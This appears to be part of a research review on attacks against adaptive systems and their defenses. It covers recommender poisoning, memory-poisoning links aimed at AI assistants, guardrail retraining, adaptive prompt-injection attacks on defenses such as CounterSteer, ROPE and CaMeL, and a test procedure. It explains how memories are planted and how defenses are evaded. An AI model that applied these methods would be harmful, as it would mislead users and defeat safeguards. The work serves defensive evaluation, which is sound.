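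Deleting the posts hid the attack from users but did not undo its effect on the ranking. Twitter's stored state evidently still reflected the deleted activity, much as an agent's memory can keep a poisoned lesson after the original web page is gone.

### Whether the loop amplifies a small push

Suppose that each click improves an item's position enough to bring in $r$ further clicks on average. A push of $k$ fake clicks then brings $kr$ genuine ones, which bring $kr^2$ more, and so on. If $r$ is below 1, the total is

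$$k + kr + kr^2 + \dots = \frac{k}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, 100 fake clicks bring in 100 genuine ones in total before the effect dies out. With $r$ above 1, each round is larger than the last until there are no more interested people to reach. Real rankings are less smooth because a short list either shows an item or leaves it out. If the fake clicks don't get the item onto the list, they may bring in no genuine clicks at all.

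In simulations, how well an attack on a recommender system works depends on the ranking method. Li, Shao and Lyu (2026), in *CoSimRec*, simulated 200 users and 1,000 items, with a group of coordinated accounts promoting 40 of the items. They measured the promoted items' share of ordinary users' recommendation lists with and without the attack. When the system ranked items by popularity, the attack raised that share by 47 percentage points on music data and 14 on film data. When the system recommended items at random, the attack had practically no effect.

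This is weaker evidence of amplification than it seems. The coordinated accounts made 1,120 interactions over 30 steps, which is a large number for such a small population. The comparison also combines the direct effect of those interactions with whatever ordinary users added afterward, so it gives no estimate of $r$. The simulated users followed a fixed formula that was not fitted to real behavior.

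The same simulations contain evidence of dilution. With LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of links between users and items, fake profiles had essentially no effect at injection levels up to 15%. The effect was tiny at 20%, and at 25% the promoted film took about 3.5% more of the available space. Profiles that rated only the target had almost no effect at any level, which fits the reason given above for adding popular films. The jump between 20% and 25% looks like a cutoff, but it was seen with only one type of profile and five runs per film.

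An attack can also build up in stages. *The Like Trap* (Li, 2026) studied AI agents that manage social media accounts on a simulated platform, where an agent's likes affect which posts it sees next. A chain of posts gradually steered the agent's feed, because each like made it easier to get the next post into the feed. Eventually the system recommended the attacker's posts even when they were too unlike the agent's interests to qualify by similarity alone.

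Outside simulations, the Twitter attacks show that a burst lasting about a minute can win worldwide visibility. In the YouTube test, a week of visits often changed nothing for the public. Neither study measured how many genuine clicks followed. A push seems most likely to grow when the system ranks by recent popularity, when little honest data competes with it, and when it is just large enough to reach a visible list.

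### What platforms do about it

Platforms can make accounts harder to get, for example by requiring a phone number, or limit how much each account or network address can do. This may not be enough, since in theory attackers can mislead some bandit algorithms with relatively few fake ratings. But making accounts harder to get also helps indirectly, because it pushes attackers to reuse the ones they have.

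In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) measured how much account reuse helps detect manipulation. Their method first looks for unusual overall patterns in ratings or engagement, without considering who was involved. It then adds up the evidence against each account that took part. The researchers kept the manipulated events the same and varied how often the same accounts appeared in them. With the least reuse, the method distinguished manipulating accounts from ordinary ones no better than chance. With the most reuse, when a manipulating account was compared with an ordinary one, the method gave the manipulating account the higher score about 80% of the time.

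That is useful evidence for an investigator, but banning accounts on such a score alone would hurt many honest users. The attackers on Twitter also reused accounts, and Elmas and colleagues found many of those accounts still active. Stolen accounts also weaken this defense, because the attacker doesn't pay to register them and their earlier history is genuine.

Rate limits have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues recommend looking for many users who share a network address and all do the same thing. Their own program changed addresses and spaced out its visits, and it still linked most of the pairs on 360 App Market. They did not test their recommendation on a live platform.

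Some evidence comes from defenses in use on Taobao, where *Online E-Commerce Fraud* reports a fraud detector with an accuracy of 98.16%. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common fraud is, because if 1% of cases were fraudulent, a detector that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. The paper's more informative figures come from two large datasets, where at least 97% of the cases flagged were fraudulent and the detector found at least 97% of the fraud. Such tests can only count fraud that somebody has identified.

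*FAIR* describes a milder response than a ban, which is to adjust how often Taobao shoppers see products from suspected sellers. In a two-week comparison on the live site, this reduced the exposure of fraudulent sellers. Limiting exposure interrupts the loop because products that few people see gain few genuine clicks. The platform can also act on weaker evidence, since a wrongly suspected seller loses some visibility but keeps the account.

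A platform's choice of signal may matter as much as any detector in preventing manipulation. Yelp's recommendations depended heavily on the similarity of written reviews, which are harder to fake than visits, and this may be why fake visits failed there. Fake browsing never changed one set of suggestions on Taobao's home page, apparently because Taobao used that space for products it wanted to promote. A platform can avoid manipulation by ignoring user behavior, but it then loses the benefit of adapting.

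### Links that ask an assistant to remember

Businesses now try to influence AI assistants for the same commercial reasons. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI services in email traffic over 60 days. Some of the links opened an assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize a web page and remember the company behind it as a trusted source. Companies also put such links behind buttons for AI summaries on websites.

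Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in fields including finance, health and law. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free online tools for building the links were marketed as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

The attack needs several things to happen, and Microsoft counted only the first of them.

| Stage | Evidence in Microsoft's report |
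|---|---|
| A company distributes a link | 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies |
| Someone clicks on it | No count, although the report includes a search that some customers can use to find clicks |
| The assistant stores the instruction | A demonstration with a fictional website, and a statement that results varied by assistant and over time |
| A later answer favors the company | Hypothetical examples only |

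The report is therefore good evidence that companies are trying this, and weak evidence of how often it works. Microsoft calls the technique widespread, but its count of companies comes from one channel and one period, and would leave out links that nobody emailed. The searches it recommends look for words such as "remember" and "trusted", so they could miss a prompt with different wording.

The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an incident summary that the organization labels as AI-generated, puts the number of companies at more than 50. That figure seems to be the number of prompts, not companies.

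### Fixes, and the routes they leave open

Microsoft lists four safeguards for its assistant, Copilot. It filters known attack patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content, lets users inspect and delete memories, and monitors for new attacks. Microsoft also says that in several cases, previously reported behavior no longer occurred. It gives no success rates from before and after the changes, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

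Separating instructions from outside content may help less against these links than against hidden text on a web page. The link places its text in the box where the user normally types, so the assistant receives it as the user's own request. Dash and colleagues assumed that an outsider has no access to the user's channel, so their laboratory attackers could not do this. A vendor could instead ask the user for confirmation before saving any memory that came from a prefilled prompt.

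Dash and colleagues cite two cases from 2025 of memory poisoning in other commercial systems. Rehberger reported one in Google's Gemini, and Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the other in Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. Both reports came from security researchers, so they show that the products allowed the attack, but not how often criminals used it.

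A fix for one route into memory may leave others open. Dash and colleagues distinguish four:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to save something.
- It follows a standing policy to save whatever seems important.
- It summarizes a long conversation and keeps the summary.
- It turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

Microsoft's links use the first route, and a filter for telltale words might stop many of them. The other three routes need no instruction to save anything. A false statement that looks useful can enter memory through the standing policy, and repeating it can make it more likely to survive a summary. Checking each memory's source before storing it would cover more routes than checking its wording, but Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism for tracking sources in current systems.

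### A guardrail that retrains on live traffic

A deployed safety control can also learn from what users send. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, which updates a guardrail sold by the Chinese company Sangfor. The guardrail is a small language model that screens prompts and replies for other models. SESG has been part of the guardrail's production pipeline since April 2026.

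An update begins with a suspected gap. Staff may learn of a new jailbreak from customers, internal tests or published research. SESG also searches live traffic for conversations unlike anything in the training data and alerts staff when it finds a cluster of at least 30. Staff then decide whether the cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise. If it is harmful, they write a description, including what separates it from legitimate requests, and supply at least 30 examples.

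The next steps normally run without people. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and benign samples. SESG checks them and keeps mainly those that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about. It then trains a new guardrail on these samples and all the data retained from earlier rounds. The new version passes if its F1 score, which reflects both missed threats and false alarms, is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops by no more than five points on any earlier one.

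One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. Between April and June 2026, SESG handled 14 of 15 new threats, failing only on an attack in a language for which its models could not write good training data. Retraining also reduced over-refusal. In a test of role-play requests, the original guardrail blocked 67% of benign prompts, and the retrained one blocked 1.7%.

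Ming and colleagues deliberately keep the human confirmation and argue that it makes the loop "hard to poison". This is plausible because, although someone who sends hundreds of strange messages might create a cluster, a person still decides what it means. However, their experiments do not test the claim against an attacker who tries to corrupt the updates.

Confirming that a threat is real may not be enough to prevent an overly broad rule, since SED's judge correctly confirmed a threat and SED still wrote such a rule. SESG has some protection against this because staff define the boundary and each batch contains benign samples. For a new category of harm, all the benign samples concern the same subject as the harmful ones. An attacker would have to influence the samples or the staff's understanding of the boundary, which is harder than planting one message.

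Another possible weakness is that the test for passing a new version compares each guardrail only with the one just before it, so small losses could add up. Six successive losses of five points would reduce a score of 97 to 67 without failing that test. Nothing like this happened in the reported updates, where the score on the first new threat was 96.65 after its own round and 96.24 five rounds later. Comparing every new version with the best earlier score would keep small losses from adding up.

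### What observers cannot count

Attempts are easier to count than successes. Links and bursts of posts leave public traces, but a changed memory is stored in a private account, and its owner may never connect it with a later recommendation. Detection methods are also better at finding attacks with an obvious signature. The count of fake Twitter trends is probably too low because attackers who did not delete their posts would have been harder to recognize.

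The companies that run assistants hold most of the missing evidence and choose what to publish. Outside researchers usually give them time to respond before publishing. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) describes an AI vulnerability involving Microsoft Word, for which a planned 90-day wait before publication grew to 144 days after two extensions. Such delays protect users while a company works on a fix, but the public record then lags behind what vendors know. A vendor with few published cases may have a safer product, or it may have looked less carefully or disclosed less.

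Forecasts of attacks can be mistaken for reports of real ones. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a fact that an agent trusts weeks later. A threat model describes how an attack could happen, so this one does not count as a real case.

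### Where the comparison with recommenders breaks down

A single document can carry an explicit instruction that takes full effect once an assistant stores it, while each click in a recommender system adds only a little to a count. An attacker targeting an assistant therefore doesn't need fake accounts or coordinated bursts of activity. Recommender platforms' defenses mostly look for volume, so they have little to detect when one genuine user clicks one link.

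Assistant memories also usually belong to one person, so data from honest users doesn't dilute the planted text, and the text doesn't spread to other people through a public ranking. The closest precedent in this respect is an attack on one person's profile. *Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) showed that outsiders could make chosen content more visible on YouTube, Amazon and Google by interfering with personalization. Zhang and colleagues later found that such attacks on YouTube worked better on accounts whose viewing history they had erased, so a new user's assistant might likewise be easier to influence than one with years of memories.

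An attacker gets less feedback from an assistant than from a recommender system. Someone who manipulates a recommender can often check the public list to see whether the attack worked, then try again. A company that plants a memory in an assistant can practice on its own account but can't normally see what happened in a customer's account.

The comparison with recommender systems is weakest for controls that adjust steering or weights within one conversation, because these controls have no shared popularity count to inflate. Figures for fake trends or linked products are therefore of almost no use for estimating how often attacks on these controls occur or succeed.

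## Tests of defenses against attackers who know them

Researchers often test a defense on attacks written before it existed. A good result may only mean that the old attacks no longer work and nobody has looked for new ones. Testing with a defense-aware attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack against it, gives a better idea of what a determined adversary could do. Self-adjusting controls especially need this test because their extra computation can make a standard attack tool fail even when a working attack exists.

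### Nine image defenses that adapted to their input

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defenses for image classifiers. Attackers change each pixel of a picture very slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The defenses responded to each new picture by cleaning it up or adjusting the classifier. For five of them, the table gives robust accuracy, the share of attacked pictures that the classifier still labels correctly.

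| Defense | Reported by its developers | Re-test | Same classifier without the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop control of activations | 50% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Cleaning guided by a self-supervised task | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Cleaning with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |
| Cleaning guided by an attack detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Raising the classifier's confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

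All nine defenses did worse than their developers had reported. Five of them protected a classifier that already had some resistance to attack. None improved on that classifier, and four made it slightly worse. The other four defended fragile classifiers and reached between 3.7% and 33.7%. Every defense also slowed the classifier by a factor of 2 to 518.

Of the nine defenses, closed-loop control is the closest to activation steering. For each picture, it computes corrections that pull the activations at every layer back toward the region that ordinary pictures occupy. Its developers argued that a defense-aware attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to drive the corrections to zero and could not compute gradients through the process that produces them. Croce and colleagues rejected both arguments, because a correction can be large and still fail to restore the right label,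 and an approximate gradient is enough for an attack. In their reproduction, the defended classifier labeled 34.5% of pictures correctly under an attack designed for the undefended classifier. Adapting the same attack to the defense cut this to 9.5%, and a stronger optimizer cut it to 5.6%.

The same reasoning applies to a control like AlphaSteer. An attacker can win by shrinking the correction or by finding text that the model answers despite it.

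Some of the original results came from faulty tests. A popular attack tool returned the unaltered picture whenever its attack failed. Some developers ran the tool on a resistant classifier and then tried its output on their defense, so most of the pictures they tested were unaltered.

Croce and colleagues advise testers to begin with attacks that work on the underlying model, and to use several black-box attacks to check whether the defense adds any protection. Testers should then attack the whole defense with gradients, approximating any they cannot compute, and average over any randomness or remove it. Finally, they should build an attack for the particular defense. If this tailored attack does worse than a generic one, it is probably flawed.

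These figures show that developers can badly overestimate their adaptive defenses. The figures cannot be used to predict how often controls on language models would fail, because gradient attacks work far better on images than on text.

### Twelve defenses for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found similar overestimates for language models. They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competitors collectively succeeded in every scenario.

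None of the 12 defenses steers activations or updates weights in response to the context, so the study is better evidence about how to test defenses than about self-adjustment. Knowing the design helped against MELON, a defense that runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON attributes it to an injection. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON. With information about its design, the search succeeded 95% of the time by using text that had different effects in the two runs.

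Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) reply in *AutoDojo* that fixed tests do mislead, but that attacks developed with human help are hard to reproduce. Their automated attacker is a language model that rewrites an injection six times and receives only each version's success rate. It succeeded 28.0% of the time against PIGuard, a classifier that had blocked every standard injection on GPT-4o mini. It made no progress against CaMeL, which restricts what an agent can do with retrieved data. Nasr and colleagues had not tested any defense of that kind.

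*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on average across the defenses tested on Qwen3 4B, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defense it did not break was a filter in ordinary application code that checked each reply before delivery and leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such code is well suited to looking for known secrets, but it would have more trouble recognizing harmful advice.

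Attack success rates also depend on the attacker's budget, so they are hard to interpret when the budget isn't reported. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% at the largest budget.

*AlcaTRAz* (2026) distinguishes attackers who know nothing about its defense, those who know it exists and those who know its exact rule, but its experiments cover only the first group. *RAISED* (2026) tested an optimizing attacker, but for most combinations of model and defense the attacker never received a positive signal to learn from. The paper rightly does not count those runs as evidence of robustness, since the attacker could not begin to optimize.

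### CounterSteer: an edit that is always on

*CounterSteer*, a September 2026 paper by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, describes a defense that protects agents from indirect prompt injection by making the same edit to every token of retrieved tool output, such as an email or a web page. Unlike a gate, the defense does not try to detect which tokens belong to an attack, so an attacker has no detection decision to flip. It needs to know only where tool output begins and ends, which the software that runs the model already records.

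The edit removes a direction associated with treating text as an instruction. Russinovich finds the direction separately for each model, in five steps:

1. Build pairs of episodes that differ in one respect, such as how much authority an injected instruction claims or whether the user has told the agent to follow the document.
2. Average the activations from episodes in which the model followed the injection, do the same for those in which it resisted, and subtract one average from the other.
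3. Keep directions that come out similar on separate parts of the data and that still distinguish the two outcomes at a level of claimed authority left out of the fitting.
4. Test whether the direction causes the behavior. Subtracting it should make the model follow fewer injections, and adding it should make the model follow more.
5. Refit the direction on the full set of examples and fix the layers and strength.

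The causal test rules out directions that only correlate with the decision. One candidate separated attacks cleanly, but steering along it barely changed attack success (29.9% compared with 30.3%). On Llama 3.1 8B, adding the chosen direction raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8%. Four of the five models passed the test both ways. The fifth, Gemma 4 31B, already followed every injection in the test, so adding the direction could not raise its attack success rate.

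During use, the system replaces each activation $h$ in the tool output with

$$h' = \|h\|\,\frac{h - \alpha\sigma\hat d}{\|h - \alpha\sigma\hat d\|}$$

where $\hat d$ is the direction, $\sigma$ is the typical spread of activations along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The system subtracts a fixed amount of the direction, then rescales the result to the activation's original length.

With invented numbers, let $\hat d = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha\sigma = 3$. The edit changes an injected instruction's activation from $(3, 4)$ to $(0, 4)$, which removes its component along $\hat d$, and the system then rescales it to $(0, 5)$. An ordinary token at $(0, 4)$ becomes $(-3, 4)$, or $(-2.4, 3.2)$ after rescaling. The edit therefore also changes harmless text, which AlphaSteer is designed to leave unchanged.

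An attacker might be able to get around rescaling by making activations longer. An activation twice as long as the first, $(6, 8)$, becomes $(3, 8)$ before rescaling and keeps some of the direction. Russinovich tested whether text could lengthen activations enough to exploit this. Lengthening them by 25% made attacks work again, but the best text he found lengthened them by only about 1%.

### Results by strength of attacker

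The table shows how often attacks succeeded with and without CounterSteer. A tool hijack makes the agent call a tool the user did not ask for. In parameter manipulation, the agent makes the call the user wanted, but with a value the attacker chose, such as a different payee.

| Attacker | Model | No defense | CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AgentDojo injections | GPT-OSS 20B | 47.5% | 7.9% |
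| Standard AgentDojo injections | Qwen3 30B | 48.9% | 7.2% |
| AutoDojo, six rounds of rewriting | GPT-OSS 20B | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| AutoDojo, six rounds of rewriting | Qwen3 30B | 73.0% | 18.8% |
| Replay of human attacks from an earlier contest | GPT-OSS 20B | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 |
| Best of 24 wordings, tool hijack | GPT-OSS 20B | Not tested | 3 of 18 |
| Best of 24 wordings, parameter manipulation | GPT-OSS 20B | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
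| White-box search with the exact vector | GPT-OSS 20B | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |

The AutoDojo results are the most informative because its attacker adapted to the defended agent. On GPT-OSS 20B, most of the remaining 17.5% attack success rate came from the attacker's starting texts, and rewriting them added only 2.8 percentage points. Many of the surviving attacks involved banking tasks where the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a document said. A false line on a bill is data rather than an instruction, so the edit has little to remove. Russinovich tested no more than six rounds, and the results on Gemini 4 Argon suggest that a larger budget could matter.

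The white-box attack's two successes in 52 episodes are compatible with a true success rate of up to 13%. The low figure probably reflects a weak optimizer as well as a strong defense. The attack changed only a short suffix, and Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models unreliable. AutoDojo had much less information about the defense and succeeded more often, though on different tasks. Nobody has yet searched for text that carries out an attack while using little of the direction, which would be the counterpart of evading a gate.

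Parameter manipulation is CounterSteer's clearest weakness. CounterSteer reduced the success rate of individual attempts from 70.8% to 30.3%, but an attacker who could try 24 wordings still succeeded on 13 of 18 development samples. Mild wording, such as a bland correction to a value, worked as well as claims of authority. Russinovich traced the weakness to where the model decides whether to adopt the attacker's value. Simple classifiers could barely predict that decision from activations in the retrieved text. They could predict it well once the model was writing the value, but steering at that point did not significantly help. An always-on edit gives the attacker no gate to evade, but it can still be too weak for some attacks or aimed at the wrong thing.

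*CounterSteer* also compares its defense with AGRI, a gated defense in which a classifier monitors the model's activations and, when it detects an injection, inserts a warning into the model's reasoning. After six rounds of AutoDojo, attacks on AGRI succeeded 14.3% of the time on GPT-OSS 20B, slightly less than with CounterSteer, but 41.1% on Qwen3 30B. AGRI often failed even after detecting the injection, because the model carried out the attack despite the warning. Russinovich had to rebuild most of AGRI from its published description, so the original might do better.

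### What the edit costs

On AgentDojo, agents with CounterSteer completed 93% to 100% as many harmless tasks as the same agents without it, depending on the model. The figure for GPT-OSS 20B was 94.4% after a correction for unusual spaces and dashes that the benchmark had marked as errors, and 85.2% before it.

The defense does more harm when the model must reason carefully about retrieved text. When Russinovich placed test questions inside tool output, GPT-OSS 20B did as well with the defense as without it on school mathematics, but lost 10.8 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 15.2 on a test of following detailed instructions. Random edits of the same size harmed performance on ordinary tasks at least as much, so much of the harm seems to come from changing the activations at all, rather than from the defense's particular edit. The defense also requires access to the model's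 internals, and it doesn't cover text that a user pastes into a message.

### Tracking where a value came from

Another approach lets the control adjust itself only in response to text from trusted sources. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL does this. One language model writes a plan from the user's request alone. Another reads the untrusted data but cannot use tools. A program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before any tool runs.

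In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a more flexible design. Before a task begins, a language model called the router reads the user's request and other trusted facts, but no retrieved text. It sets a rule for each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment. The rule might require the value to appear in the request itself, in a message from an authenticated sender the user named, or in protected records of the user's account. While the agent works, ordinary code labels each text by its source and blocks any call whose values break the rules.

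ROPE is a self-adjusting control, because its rules change with the task. In the notation used for the other controls, the router computes

$$u_t = g(c_t^{\text{trusted}})$$

so an attacker who can write only untrusted text cannot move $u_t$. Ma and colleagues prove that rewording untrusted text never changes whether ROPE accepts a given value. The proof assumes that the platform's labels are truthful. Rewording can still change which calls the agent attempts.

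ROPE was tested with GPT-4o mini on AgentDyn, a benchmark with open-ended tasks. The first row of the table shows results for the agent alone, and the last two rows show results with a fixed policy in place of the router.

| Policy | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| ROPE, with rules set for each task | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Accept only values in the user's request | 18.3% | 0% |
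| Accept any value the agent has found | 35.0% | 30.6% |

Adjusting the rules to each task doubled the number of tasks completed compared with the strict fixed policy, with almost no loss of security. This is good evidence that a control can depend on its context without giving outsiders control of it. AutoDojo's rewriting had negligible effect.

In the tests across all models, 51 attacks still succeeded. Of these, 23 needed no tool call because the harm was in the agent's reply, for example a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. Another 21 put harmful content, such as a phishing link, in a message to someone the user had chosen. In the other seven, the user had let a source that the attacker could write to supply a sensitive value. ROPE usually refuses in that situation, which also blocks legitimate tasks. In one test, it refused to pay an electricity bill because the payee's account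 number appeared only in the bill.

CaMeL is stricter. In AutoDojo tests with GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues found that it completed 26.3% of harmless tasks and ROPE 59.6%, compared with 66.7% without a defense. Adaptive attacks never succeeded against CaMeL and succeeded 4.4% of the time against ROPE. These results suggest that CaMeL performs much worse on ordinary tasks than an undefended agent, although *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes their performance as comparable.

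ROPE and AutoDojo share a first author, so tests by other researchers would be valuable. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a demanding test in which the attacker knows the policy and tries to forge the labels where possible and to persuade the user to approve harmful actions.

### Three ways to protect a control

An operator can keep the control fixed, restrict which text may influence it, or limit and undo its changes. The table compares these options using the attacks from earlier experiments.

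| Principle | Attacks it would stop | Attacks it would leave | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the control | Gate evasion, rerouting, harmful weight updates and poisoned rules (inferred, because nothing is left to move) | Ordinary jailbreaks, and attacks the fixed setting is too weak to stop | Measured for steering: from almost nothing to refusal of most harmless prompts |
| Restrict its sources | Injected text that adds an outsider to a channel or redirects a payment (measured for tool calls, inferred for rules and memories) | Attacks by the user, and harm that needs no guarded value | Measured for agents: ROPE completed about a fifth fewer tasks on AgentDyn |
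| Limit and undo its changes | Slow drift, and effects on later requests (measured for some image classifiers, mostly inferred for language models) | Harm done before the reversal | Measured in a few cases, including small losses of accuracy in image classifiers |

The drawbacks of a fixed control depend on where it acts. The fixed refusal vector in *PatchBench* acted on users' own requests, including harmless ones. CounterSteer has smaller drawbacks, probably because an agent rarely needs to obey instructions in retrieved text. A fixed router would send every query to the same model and lose the savings, and fixed weights would lose the gains in specialist subjects that Hu and colleagues measured. Sheng and colleagues' optimized attack on AlphaSteer also showed that a fixed control is not always more robust.

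Restricting sources works best against outsiders. A call that added an outsider to a private channel led SED to write an over-broad rule. A check like ROPE's should have blocked that call, because the outsider's name appeared only in untrusted text. This is an inference, since nobody has run the two defenses together, and SED might also learn from blocked attempts.

The same check offers little protection when the attacker is the user. Router prefixes, escalating conversations, OEP's misleading problems and the links that Microsoft found all arrive as the user's own input. For stored memories, an operator would also need the source tracking that Dash and colleagues found lacking in current systems.

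Undoing changes limits how far an attack spreads, but it may come too late for the first victim. Antonelli and colleagues successfully attacked models whose weights reset after every answer. Altered conversations and copied memories can also outlast a reset.

Limiting a change in advance avoids this delay. In ROPE, cheaper models used as routers sometimes loosened the rules too far, and attacks then succeeded up to 5.8% of the time. When Ma and colleagues prevented routers from loosening any rule below its default, no attack succeeded, but the share of harmless tasks completed with the cheaper routers fell from 20.0–23.3% to 15.0–18.3%. A steering control could similarly have a minimum refusal strength that no prompt can lower, but its effect on harmless requests would need its own test.

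### A procedure for testing a self-adjusting control

These steps apply to steering, routing, weight updates and stored rules. The last two matter mainly when the control keeps state.

1. **Run the same inputs with the control on and off, and record the control signal.** Include a fixed version of the control, so that any benefit of self-adjustment is visible. If the control learns, add runs in which it learns from unrelated harmless text, as Feng and colleagues did.
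2. **Give the attacker the design, and then the exact settings.** Begin with attacks that succeed when the control is off. Let the attacker optimize for the harmful outcome, because an attack can succeed without reducing the control signal. Use people as well as automated search, and report success at several query budgets. Treat a search that never received a useful signal as a failed test of the defense, not as a success for it.
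3. **Run harmless traffic through the same system.** Include prompts that resemble attacks, long conversations and tasks that depend on retrieved text. Measure completed work and running costs as well as refusals, since an agent can fail a task without refusing it. Then let an attacker try to cause refusals on purpose.
4. **Attack from one account and measure from another.** Keep the second account's inputs the same, and run an identical copy of the service without the attack, because shared systems also change on their own. Repeat with different amounts of honest traffic to find out how large a share of the data the attacker needs.
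5. **Stop the attack and keep measuring.** Send ordinary traffic and check at intervals whether the effect fades. Then use the operator's own reset or deletion tools and test again, with the old conversation history both kept and removed.
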